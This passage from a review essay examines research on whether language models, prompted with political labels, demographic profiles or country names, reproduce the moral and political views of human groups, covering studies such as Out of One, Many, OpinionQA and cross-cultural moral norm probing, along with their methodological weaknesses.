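| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 |

By default, DaVinci2 was only slightly closer to conservatives than to moderates. The difference was 0.25, or 0.05 per foundation on a scale from 0 to 5. The liberal prompt moved it much closer to liberals, but it was still closer to moderates. With the same prompt, it was closest to liberals when compared with a separate sample of Korean students.

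The conservative prompt moved DaVinci2 further from liberals, as expected, but it also doubled its distance from conservatives. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this mainly to fairness, which real conservatives rate highly and the prompted model did not. They suggest the model had learned a caricature of conservatism. Kang and colleagues' finding that simulated people's traits are too strongly correlated supports this interpretation.

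DaVinci2's conservative profile was not a simple blend of its default profile and an accurate picture of conservatives. If the model's own values had carried over into its prompted answers in this way, each prompted profile would lie between the default and the real group's profile. The liberal result fits this pattern, since prompting reduced the distance from real liberals from 4.03 to 2.53, or 63% of the original. The same proportion would have put the conservative profile 0.77 from real conservatives, and no such blend could have put it further away than the default, at 1.23. The observed distance was 2.44. DaVinci2 could still have blended its default with an inaccurate picture of conservatives.

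The other four models' scores did not move towards those of the matching human groups in the same way. So the evidence that political prompts can steer questionnaire answers comes mostly from one post-trained model, which Abdulhai and colleagues chose for closer study because its scores were closest to human scores.

The researchers also tested whether the models' moral profiles depend on unrelated context by putting 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's scores for fairness and loyalty changed little, while its scores for care and authority changed more. PaLM's scores were steadier overall. This stability is hard to interpret because a random passage gives little evidence about who is filling in the questionnaire, so a model that represents a mixture of possible authors would not be expected to change its answers much either.

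Abdulhai and colleagues then put DaVinci2 in a conversation with a fundraiser for the charity Save the Children. If it agreed to give, it chose among five amounts from $10 to $250. They ran 20 conversations for each prompt. The average donation was about $93 with no prompt, $96 with the liberal prompt, $79 with the moderate one and $24 with the conservative one. Under the conservative prompt, the model refused to give in about seven out of ten conversations.

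In the donation task, the label changed the model's choices and not only its reasons, but the change did not match how people behave. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that American conservatives give more to charity than liberals do. They also gave the model prompts that each raised one moral foundation, and the loyalty prompt, "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", produced the largest average donation, about $145. Loyalty is supposed to be a conservative concern, yet the loyalty and conservative prompts had opposite effects. The wording may explain some of this, since a speaker who would die for a country has already expressed a willingness to make sacrifices.

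### Models that called themselves liberals

The claim that GPT-3-family models have conservative moral foundations even when they speak as liberals comes from a study by Park and colleagues. They tested only text-davinci-003, whose post-training included reinforcement learning, so the result is not direct evidence about base models. They let the model report its own politics instead of telling it to be a liberal. In each of 1,030 runs, a survey first asked for the respondent's politics, on a scale from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", and then asked how relevant various concerns are to right and wrong. The model chose "strongly conservative", the last option, in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs because that option was now last.

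The model had therefore chosen its political label by the position of the answer, and that label was in the text when it answered the moral questions. Park and colleagues compared its scores with those of large human samples.

| Foundation | Runs that chose "strongly liberal" | Runs that chose "strongly conservative" | Human liberals | Human conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 3.48 |
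| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 3.44 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 3.03 |
| Authority | 3.36 | 3.34 | 1.88 | 2.81 |
| Sanctity | 2.88 | 3.07 | 1.44 | 2.88 |

When the model called itself liberal, it was closer to human conservatives (a distance of 2.92) than to human liberals (3.34) by the measure that Abdulhai and colleagues used. By two other measures, it was closest to moderates. Park and colleagues conclude that the model leans right under either label, though less so when it has called itself liberal.

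The individual scores are more mixed. The self-described liberals score close to human liberals on care, fairness and loyalty. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups is in authority and sanctity, and on authority the self-described liberals score higher than even human conservatives. Few people combine a liberal's indifference to loyalty with such a strong regard for authority, so "right-leaning" describes the profile poorly.

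The measure also favours a conservative result. Conservatives rate the five foundations fairly evenly, so a model that does the same, for example because it tends to rate everything as relevant, will look conservative whether or not it has learned a conservative outlook. Someone who answered 3 to every question would be 1.26 from the human conservatives in the table and 5.59 from the liberals. Neither group of model runs is that close to the conservatives. The same problem affects Abdulhai and colleagues' results, since they describe DaVinci2's default profile as more even than its liberal one.

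The self-chosen label had a small effect. The differences on the five foundations add up to 4.39 between human liberals and conservatives and 0.60 between the two groups of model runs, about a seventh as much. On authority, the model runs differed slightly in the opposite direction from the human difference.

Park and colleagues also asked the model whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, and the answer was no in all 1,030 runs. It was still no in all 982 runs in which they asked the model to respond as a person with a random combination of demographic traits, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. In the two human samples they compare, 11% and 17% of people thought the push permissible. A common core would explain why the majority verdict stays the same across speakers, but not why a minority of that size disappears.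 The missing minority suggests that this model's range of answers was too narrow.

### Tweets by real partisans

He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with text written by liberals and conservatives instead of using the questionnaire. They tested 36 models, both base (pretrained only) and instruction-tuned. Two of the base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, are OpenAI's later replacements for the original GPT-3 base models. Davinci-002 is a different model from the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 in Simmons's study.

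The study by He and colleagues took its human text from two collections of tweets, one about COVID-19 and the other about abortion in the United States. The researchers estimated each user's politics from the news outlets the user linked to. They divided the tweets into narrow topics, such as mask mandates, and had each model write 2,000 tweets on each topic. Base models received document openings, such as "Here's a tweet regarding [topic] from a conservative standpoint:", and instruction-tuned models received requests to write a tweet. Separate classifiers then scored every tweet, human or generated, for eleven emotions and the moral foundations.

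For a model $f$ and a human group $g$, He and colleagues defined alignment over $n$ topics as

$$S(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \mathrm{JSD}\big(\hat{D}(t_i), D(t_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $\hat{D}(t_i)$ is the distribution of emotions or moral sentiments in the model's tweets on topic $t_i$, and $D(t_i)$ is the distribution in the group's tweets. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. An alignment of 1 would therefore be a perfect match. As a benchmark, they calculated the alignment between the liberals' tweets and the conservatives' tweets.

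With no political label in the prompt, nearly all the models differed more from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups differed from each other. Every model was closer to liberals on COVID-19, but the models had no consistent leaning on abortion. He and colleagues suggest that the models learned about COVID-19 largely from social media, where liberals are more prominent, while the abortion debate is much older and the pretraining text about it is more balanced.

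Adding a label had almost no visible effect on base models. For almost all of them, the liberal and conservative prompts led to nearly the same alignment scores. He et al. acknowledge that their prompts may be the reason, and some of the prompts leave the speaker unclear. For example, "On Twitter, a conservative says about [topic]:" could open a report by a journalist or a joke by an opponent, so a base model has to give some probability to both.

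The test could also miss real changes, because He and colleagues counted a label as effective only if it changed how close the model's tweets were to those of a human group. A model whose tweets became angrier under one label and more hopeful under the other could remain equally far from the human tweets. Simmons's results are compatible with this null result. Some of the label effects Simmons found were only a point or two in the share of moral words, and effects that small would probably not show up on He and colleagues' charts.

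Labels worked on most of the instruction-tuned models. On COVID-19, eight of the twelve moved closer to the group named in the prompt. However, either label brought these models' tweets closer to both groups, and the conservative label had the larger effect. He et al. think a word like "conservative" or "liberal" moves the model towards political writing in general, where both sides share a tone.

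Even after steering, nearly all the instruction-tuned models were less similar to either liberals or conservatives than the two groups were to each other, and GPT-3.5 was the least similar of all. On COVID-19, all the instruction-tuned models stayed closer to liberals even when the prompt asked for a conservative tweet. He and colleagues also examined tweets about mask mandates by two post-trained models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2's chat version. By default and with the liberal label, these tweets expressed much less anger and disgust than human tweets, and much more optimism. The conservative label shifted them towards negative emotions, which brought them closer to human tweets. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models associate conservatives with negative emotions.

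The comparison slightly favours human writers. The moral classifier's training data included human tweets from the same two debates, so it may recognise moral language better in human tweets than in generated ones. Tweets about masks also differ in tone, so a model could match a conservative's view of mask mandates exactly and still score badly because the tone of its tweets is too positive.

### From reasons and tone to verdicts

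*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 by asking them, without a persona, to support or oppose policies from American election surveys. The models scored near the political centre on both the 2022 and the 2024 survey, except that Llama leaned towards the Democrats on the 2022 items. These scores came from a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, not from moderate ones, and the answers were at least as inconsistent as the median voter's. Conservative scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire therefore look more like a product of that questionnaire and of those post-trained models than a general trait of GPT-style training.

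The order of the answer options, which produced the conservatives and liberals in Park and colleagues' study, also affects base models. The same researchers had to exclude the base version of Mistral Nemo because it always chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions. A persona experiment on such a model would find no effect of the label, but the model's answers would not depend on the question either. Researchers therefore need to vary the order and wording of the answers before they conclude that a base model has the same view under every label.

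There is some evidence that political labels change verdicts, though it comes from post-trained models. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o played personas with various political outlooks and judged moral dilemmas told by the person involved. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most, and libertarian-left personas were more lenient. But every persona's average verdict leaned toward blaming the narrator, as did GPT-4o's with no persona.

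*Persona Perspectives* (2026) comes closer to the design that Simmons's study lacks. Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a liberal or conservative persona and asked "I want [action]. Is this wrong?" about controversial actions, 150 from each side of politics. The model answered yes or no. The personas seem to have been in the system prompt, the instructions that chat models receive before a conversation, so the model was probably the post-trained version.

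A similar test on a base model would need only a small change to Simmons's method, and the OPT weights are public. One of his templates reads "As a conservative, this is a moral thing to do because", and another version uses "immoral". A researcher could stop the prompt after "this is" and compare the probabilities of "a moral thing" and "an immoral thing" under each label. Simmons used everyday acts, and people agree on the verdict for most of them, so even a model that imitated liberal and conservative authors perfectly should give nearly the same verdicts under both labels. To see whether the label can reverse a verdict, the test would also need acts on which liberals and conservatives disagree.

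## Comparisons with American survey respondents

The label experiments compared models with a whole group's average scores or typical tone. Surveys allow a stricter comparison because they record each person's age, party and answers. A researcher can describe each person in a prompt, have the model answer as them, and check whether the model's answers depend on traits such as age and party as real people's answers do.

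Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known study of this kind, *Out of One, Many*. They used davinci, the original GPT-3, which is a base model. Their outcomes were votes, answers to an election survey, and the words used to describe party supporters. These are political opinions and reports of behaviour, and hardly any are moral judgments.

### One profile for each real person

Argyle and colleagues took their human data from a survey in which Americans described the two parties, and from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. For each respondent, they wrote a first-person text stating that person's traits, and GPT-3 continued it. They call this text a backstory, but "profile" is a better word because the text is more like a list of identity labels than a life story. They call the simulated respondents as a group a silicon sample.

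The method is meant to correct the prior, which gives too much weight to the kinds of people who write online. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ is the speaker's background, then

$$P(V)=\int P(V\mid B)\,P(B)\,dB$$

A model learns its own $P(B)$ from its training text. Silicon sampling replaces it with the backgrounds of people in a nationally representative survey and takes only $P(V\mid B)$ from the model. In the invented example of the family shop, the model's own prior gave "wrong" a probability of 0.59. If the outlooks of the newsletter, the advice column and the careers blog make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, a researcher can prompt the model as each in those proportions and get 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. This works only if the model predicts each kind of speaker correctly, because reweighting does not correct errors in $P(V\mid B)$.

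### The four criteria of algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues define algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. They assume that a model's text comes from a combination of many distributions and not from a single one, which is the mixture over authors under another name. They propose four criteria:

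- **Social science Turing test.** People cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- **Backward continuity.** People who read a response can infer key facts about the speaker described in the prompt.
- **Forward continuity.** The response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence.** The responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

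"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical thresholds for its criteria and requires repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. That is reasonable for a new method, but it leaves unclear what result would have counted as a failure. The criteria also differ in how well they test whether a model contains a mixture of outlooks. A fluent model with one fixed outlook could pass the Turing test, but it would do badly on backward continuity and pattern correspondence, which both require the output to change with the speaker.

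### Words for the other party

In the original survey, respondents listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 generated the same kind of lists from each respondent's profile. Argyle and colleagues then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists without knowing which came from the model.

The judges thought that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists came from humans, a difference well within chance. They rated 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's as extreme. They correctly guessed whether the writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing. So the profile did affect GPT-3's words. But each list had only four words, and passing a Turing test with four words is much easier than with a paragraph of moral argument.

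### Votes in three elections

For the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, the profiles included up to ten facts from the ANES: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the American flag, and state. The last two were not available for 2020. Each prompt ended with "In 2016, I voted for", with the year changed to match the election, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two main candidates. They counted a probability above 0.5 for the Republican as a Republican vote.

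| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, ANES | Agreement, all voters | Agreement, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | 89% | 53% |

Argyle and colleagues also report tetrachoric correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for the three elections. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly two yes-or-no variables would correlate if each reflected an underlying leaning on a continuous scale. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include how people voted in 2020.

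These figures are impressive, but the profiles named the speaker's party and ideology, and most Americans vote for their party. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans in every election, but little better than chance among pure independents, for whom party affiliation helps least. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are the hardest voters for anyone to predict, since they are the most conflicted and the least interested in politics. That is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that much of the headline agreement shows only that GPT-3 has learned that people vote for their own party. Moral views are rarely so closely tied to a single fact about the speaker, and a profile of this kind would not settle what someone thinks about leaving the family shop.

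### Why the correlations are better evidence than the averages

In the third and most demanding study, Argyle and colleagues laid out the 2016 survey as an interview, in which an interviewer offers a list of answers and the respondent picks one. The prompt contained a person's real answers to eleven questions, and GPT-3 answered the twelfth. They repeated this for each question in turn and measured the association between every pair of variables with Cramer's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. Pairs that were strongly or weakly associated in people's answers were similarly associated in GPT-3's. The mean difference between the human and GPT-3 values was 0.026.

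Matching the associations is better evidence for a mixture than matching the averages. A model that gave every profile a 0.477 probability of voting for Trump in 2016 would match the ANES average exactly, but its votes would be unrelated to party, church attendance or age, and would agree with the real respondents' votes only about half the time. A single undecided speaker could produce that average, but not a pattern in which churchgoers answer one way and people who never attend answer another.

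A model can also get the associations right while missing the average. In the vote study, GPT-3's average was furthest from the human average in 2020, the year with the highest correlation.

The interview study shows less than it first seems to, because eleven of the twelve answers in each prompt came from a real person, so GPT-3 never had to produce a whole set of consistent views. The paired-answer test described earlier requires more, since the model has to supply both answers itself without being told who is speaking.

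The correlations also do not rule out a model that has its own values and imitates others well. If a quarter of each answer came from the model's own outlook, the differences between groups would shrink by about a quarter. An association of 0.40 would fall to roughly 0.30, which a researcher would notice, but one of 0.10 would fall only to about 0.075. An average gap of 0.026 is therefore compatible with an influence of that size if most of the human associations are weak. Testing for this influence would require examining the strongest associations separately.

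*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also criticizes comparing variables in pairs, because this misses how a whole set of answers fits together. It instead uses multiple correspondence analysis, which places every answer on a map so that answers given by the same people lie near each other. A second procedure then aligns the model's map with the human one and measures the remaining mismatch.

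### Whose opinions the models matched by default

Argyle and colleagues gave the model a good deal of information about individual people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) instead asked which groups a model resembles when the prompt names no speaker. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. Few of the questions ask for moral verdicts. Four are about abortion and ten are about sexuality.

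They tested nine models, four of which they class as base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from the company AI21 Labs. They caution that j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning. The other five had post-training. Each question came with lettered options, and the researchers read off the probability of each letter as the next token. They then measured how well a model's distribution of answers matched a group's:

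$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of options, and $\mathcal{WD}$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved along the answer scale that turns one distribution into the other. Answering "a fair amount" when the respondents said "a great deal" therefore lowers the score less than answering "not at all". A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

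All 60 human groups were closer in opinion to the overall population than any model was. Most models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change. The base models came closest to lower-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, educated and wealthier people. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar snapshots of the internet.

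The researchers then named a group in the prompt in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. They did this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. The table gives scores for davinci, the base model that Argyle and colleagues used, and for the post-trained text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci, no group named | davinci, options shuffled | davinci, group named | text-davinci-003, no group named | text-davinci-003, group named |
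|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.845 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.705 | 0.755 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.828 | 0.721 | 0.773 |

Naming the group brought every model except ada closer to that group's answers, but the gains were modest, and models that matched some groups better than others by default still did so afterwards. The gains may also overstate the effect of the label. For each question, Santurkar and colleagues kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the human answers, so some improvement would occur by chance. Any extra text before the question also seems to help. In a separate check, they added only an instruction to read the question carefully and select one option, and davinci's scores rose by 0.04 to 0.05 for every age group, compared with gains of 0.05 to 0.07 for davinci in the table.

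The scores also measure only how close the model came to conservatives when the prompt named conservatives, not how close the same answers came to liberals. That second comparison matters for the mixture because a prompt that made the model better at answering surveys in general would bring its answers closer to both groups.

### Answers that follow the letters

The strongest objection to this line of work is that the models may not be answering the questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compared models' answers to questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, with those of the US population. The models' answers depended mainly on the order and labels of the options, and were close to chance once the researchers randomised these.

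This would undermine the default scores in OpinionQA, because random answers can score high on its scale. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on a question with four options. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83 against that group, but only 0.64 against a more united group that splits 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. The model would seem closer to the divided group even though its answers reflect neither group's opinions.

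Several of Santurkar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Ada, the smallest model they tested, at 350 million parameters, had the highest default match with every ideological group. It was also the only model whose match did not improve when the prompt named a group. On questions with a "refused" option, davinci gave that option a probability of about 14% and j1-grande about 21%, while 1.5% of real respondents chose it. If four answers and a refusal were equally likely, each would have a probability of 20%.

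Santurkar and colleagues anticipated the problem and repeated their analysis with the options in random order. They report that all the scores dropped slightly and the overall trends stayed the same. In their tables, however, davinci's group scores rise. Its match with Republicans goes from 0.769 to 0.787 and its match with Democrats from 0.781 to 0.784, so a slight lean towards Democrats becomes a slight lean towards Republicans. Text-davinci-003 still leans towards Democrats after shuffling, matching them at 0.703 and Republicans at 0.656. This post-trained model's lean therefore looks real, while davinci's lean on this test is too small and unstable to count as a political outlook.

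They also point out that people are sensitive to the order of options, and that Pew does not shuffle options that form a scale, because the order carries meaning. That explains why shuffling might lower a model's match with human data, but not why a base model would put so much probability on refusing.

A defender of the mixture account could also reply that the format failed to bring out a survey respondent. Most documents that list a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer" are probably exams, where the correct letter is about equally often A, B, C or D. Nearly equal probabilities are then a good prediction of the next letter and carry no information about anyone's opinions. This reply is plausible, but it should not count as evidence for the mixture account, because it could explain almost any flat result.

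### Whether the objection reaches Argyle's format

The objection does not apply to the word lists, which had no answer options, or to the vote study, which had no letters or list of options. In the vote study, the model might still have assigned a higher probability to one candidate's name for reasons unrelated to the speaker, but a constant preference of that kind would shift the answers for every profile in the same direction. It could distort the average but could not make the answers follow the speaker's party.

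The interview study is more vulnerable to option-order effects, because the interviewer offered a list of options and GPT-3 may have favoured some positions in it. But if a model always chose the last option, its answers would be unrelated to the eleven answers in the prompt, and the associations would be near zero. GPT-3's associations were close to the human ones. An option-order effect could therefore distort the averages in that study but could not by itself produce its main result.

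Copying is a more serious worry, because the prompt contains eleven earlier answers. If several questions share the options "yes" and "no", a model that repeats the most common earlier answer will produce some association between the answers to those questions, even if it infers nothing about the person. Rerunning the interviews with shuffled and reworded options would show how much of the agreement remains.

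*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) revisits the interview study as part of a broader argument about choices of this kind. It reports that the performance of silicon samples varies with how the researcher sets them up, but not in a consistent pattern. A configuration that reproduces one feature of the human data well may fail entirely on another. Silicon samples often predicted the correlations in human data about as well as one half of the human sample predicted the other half, but a researcher without human data cannot tell which configuration to trust.

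### Stereotypes and missing variety

Another criticism is that a model given a profile reproduces the typical view of a group and misses the variation within it. If 70% of a group approve of something and the model has every member approve, it gets the majority view right but leaves out the other 30%. Exaggerating the differences between groups is a separate error, and a model can make either one without the other.

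The clearest example of narrowed answers in these studies is text-davinci-003, which gave one option a probability above 0.99 on most OpinionQA questions. To see whether this was noise, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each human group's answers until nearly all the weight fell on the most common one, then compared the model with these sharpened answers. Text-davinci-003 came closer to liberals and moderates under this comparison, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was 99%. They describe the result as almost a caricature of those groups. But this model was trained with reinforcement learning, and the refusal figures suggest that the base models in the same study spread their answers too evenly. Comparisons of base and post-trained versions of the same model are needed to show how much of the narrowing comes from post-training.

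The word lists give some evidence against the charge that davinci stereotypes when given a profile. Stereotyped lists should be more extreme than human ones, and the writer's party should be easier to guess. Judges found GPT-3's lists about as extreme as the human ones and guessed the party correctly less often. The vote study can't settle the question because it counts every probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote. This treats a profile at 0.55 like one at 0.95 and discards variety that the model may have predicted. A better test would compare the raw probabilities with the share of real voters fitting each profile who voted Republican.

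Kang and colleagues found that simulated people's traits go together too neatly, which is a reason to expect stereotypes from base models too, particularly when a profile is short. Some researchers have tried to fix this with much longer life stories. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which silicon samples matched people on some outcomes and distorted groups on others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* describes the evidence on silicon samples as overwhelmingly American, and warns that a match with American respondents may not carry over to a place like Singapore, which has several languages, ethnic groups and religions.

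## Comparisons with moral surveys across countries

The American polls contain few moral verdicts and cover only one country, but two international surveys collect such verdicts directly. In the World Values Survey, respondents rate how justifiable an act is on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Its seventh wave, which began in 2017, covers 19 acts, including divorce, homosexuality, abortion, taking bribes and wife-beating. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, people in 40 countries said whether each of eight things, such as divorce, gambling or drinking alcohol, was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

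To compare these answers with a model, researchers average them for each country and act, then rescale the averages so that −1 means complete condemnation and 1 means complete acceptance. Averaging hides disagreement within a country, but the averages still differ widely between countries on casual sex and much less on violence against other people. A good model should reproduce both patterns.

### Scoring a pair of opposed sentences

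The standard method comes from Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*. They start a sentence with a country and an act, then compare the probabilities a model gives to two opposed endings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "In Brazil getting a divorce is" a model gives "right" a probability of 0.004 and "wrong" a probability of 0.002. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.004/0.002) = 0.69, and a positive score means acceptance. If the probabilities for another country are 0.002 and 0.006, its score is −1.10.

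Ramezani and Xu average the scores from five pairs of endings: always/never justifiable, morally good/bad, right/wrong, ethically right/wrong and ethical/unethical. For a sentence $s$,

$$MS(s)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log\frac{P(s^{+}_{iT}\mid s^{+}_{i<T})}{P(s^{-}_{iT}\mid s^{-}_{i<T})}$$

where $s^{+}_{i}$ and $s^{-}_{i}$ are the approving and condemning versions, and $T$ marks the last token of each.

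Using only the last token works for "right" and "wrong", but not for "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", which end in the same word. Suppose the model gives "always" a probability of 0.020 and "never" 0.005, and then gives "justifiable" 0.002 after "always" and 0.006 after "never". The approving sentence is more probable overall (0.00004 against 0.00003), so the score should be 0.29. The last-token formula compares only 0.002 with 0.006 and gives −1.10, which counts as condemnation. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences avoids this error.

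Ramezani and Xu evaluate a model by correlating its scores with the survey averages across all country-act pairs, 1,028 for the World Values Survey and 312 for Pew. A model that ignored the country but rated stealing as morally worse than divorce everywhere would still have a positive correlation. Prompts that name no country are therefore needed as a comparison, to show what the country's name contributes.

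### What the country's name adds

Ramezani and Xu tested three sizes of GPT-2, which are base models, and text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning. They also tested Sentence-BERT, a network further trained to represent whole sentences. They scored text-davinci-002 with sentence pairs and with a multiple-choice question. The multiple-choice results may be subject to the option-order effects described above. The table gives correlations for the largest GPT-2 and for text-davinci-002.

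| Model and survey | No country named | "In [country] ..." | "People in [country] believe ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, World Values Survey | 0.226 | 0.207 | −0.07 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pew | 0.157 | 0.468 | 0.19 |
| text-davinci-002, sentence pairs, World Values Survey | 0.346 | 0.411 | 0.078 |
| text-davinci-002, sentence pairs, Pew | 0.340 | 0.503 | 0.539 |
| text-davinci-002, multiple choice, World Values Survey | 0.330 | 0.352 | not tested |
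| text-davinci-002, multiple choice, Pew | 0.391 | 0.657 | not tested |

Naming the country didn't help GPT-2 Large on the World Values Survey and helped text-davinci-002 only slightly, but it helped both models a great deal on Pew. The Pew result for GPT-2 Large is the best evidence here that naming a country can move a base model's moral judgments towards that country's actual survey responses. Ramezani and Xu also checked whether memorization could explain the results for text-davinci-002. The model could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, but the scores and country rankings it generated differed from the real ones.

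The last column shows that the results can depend on the wording of the prompt. Changing the opening to "People in [country] believe" turned a small positive correlation for GPT-2 Large into a small negative one on the World Values Survey. The change had a larger effect on a separate test of whether the acts that divide countries most in the survey also have the most varied scores in the model. For GPT-2 Medium, the correlation on this test was 0.734 with the first opening and −0.357 with the second.

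The same models did much better on a set of 100 moral statements rated by English speakers, about half of whom were from North America and Europe. With no country in the prompt, the GPT-2 models' correlations with these ratings were between 0.76 and 0.80. Some of the difference is due to the statements, many of which concern acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as killing people, so the result doesn't measure how much better the models know the morals of English speakers than those of other people.

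Ramezani and Xu also found that the models' scores were closer to the survey for rich Western countries than for others, and closer for Europe, North America and Oceania than for Africa, Asia and South America. GPT-2 overestimated the acceptability of abortion outside the rich West, but it also underestimated the acceptability of homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage within it, so the errors were not simply Western opinions applied everywhere. Both errors shrink the difference between the two groups of countries. GPT-2 also overestimated the acceptability of political violence and terrorism outside the rich West, which looks more like a stereotype. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text often mentions such violence together with non-English-speaking countries, and that a model may treat the association as approval.

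### Training on the survey answers

Ramezani and Xu then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on survey answers written as sentences, such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable." They used up to 100 answers for each act in each country, which came to about 82,000 sentences for the World Values Survey. The training still consisted of predicting the next word, so it did not turn the model into an assistant.

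The correlation on a held-out random fifth of the country-act pairs rose from 0.271 to 0.832. On 11 held-out countries, it rose from 0.225 to 0.759, but the model had seen every act in training and could have done well just by learning how people generally rank them. On four held-out acts, the correlation rose only from 0.286 to 0.508.

The fine-tuning lowered the correlation with the English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to between 0.70 and 0.72, and similar training on Pew answers lowered it to between 0.61 and 0.67. This is expected on the mixture account, since the new sentences give more weight to speakers whom the original corpus underrepresented. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports another drawback of fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers, a trade-off between matching a culture and preserving the diversity of its answers.

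### Multilingual and larger models

A model trained on many languages might know more about moral views outside the West. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) tested English-only and multilingual models against both surveys. With the "In [country]" opening, the English-only models had correlations of −0.40, 0.12 and −0.23 with the Pew averages. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience project, did best, but all the models fell well short of matching the surveys. The test used BLOOMZ-560M, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned on tasks after pretraining, so its lead may have come from the fine-tuning rather than from multilingual pretraining.

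In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scores of five small models varied. On the World Values Survey, the human averages had a variance of 0.075, and the models' scores had variances between 0.004 and 0.021. The models also rated the acts as more acceptable than people did, with mean scores between 0.10 and 0.47, compared with −0.58 in the survey. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because the models' scores are differences in log probabilities, which have no natural unit. Their spread depends on how researchers rescale them, and their average depends partly on how common words such as "right" are in English. Ranking the acts by how much their scores vary avoids the problem of units, but the models did badly on this too. None of the five models gave its most varied scores to the acts that divided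 countries most in the survey.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to much larger models. The table shows some of their correlations.

| Model | Parameters | Post-training | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | None | 0.007 | −0.256 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | None | −0.078 | 0.001 |
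| BLOOM | 176 billion | None | −0.048 | not available |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | Unclear | −0.329 | −0.602 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | Yes | 0.440 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70 billion | Yes | 0.036 | −0.038 |
| GPT-4o | not public | Yes | 0.504 | 0.618 |

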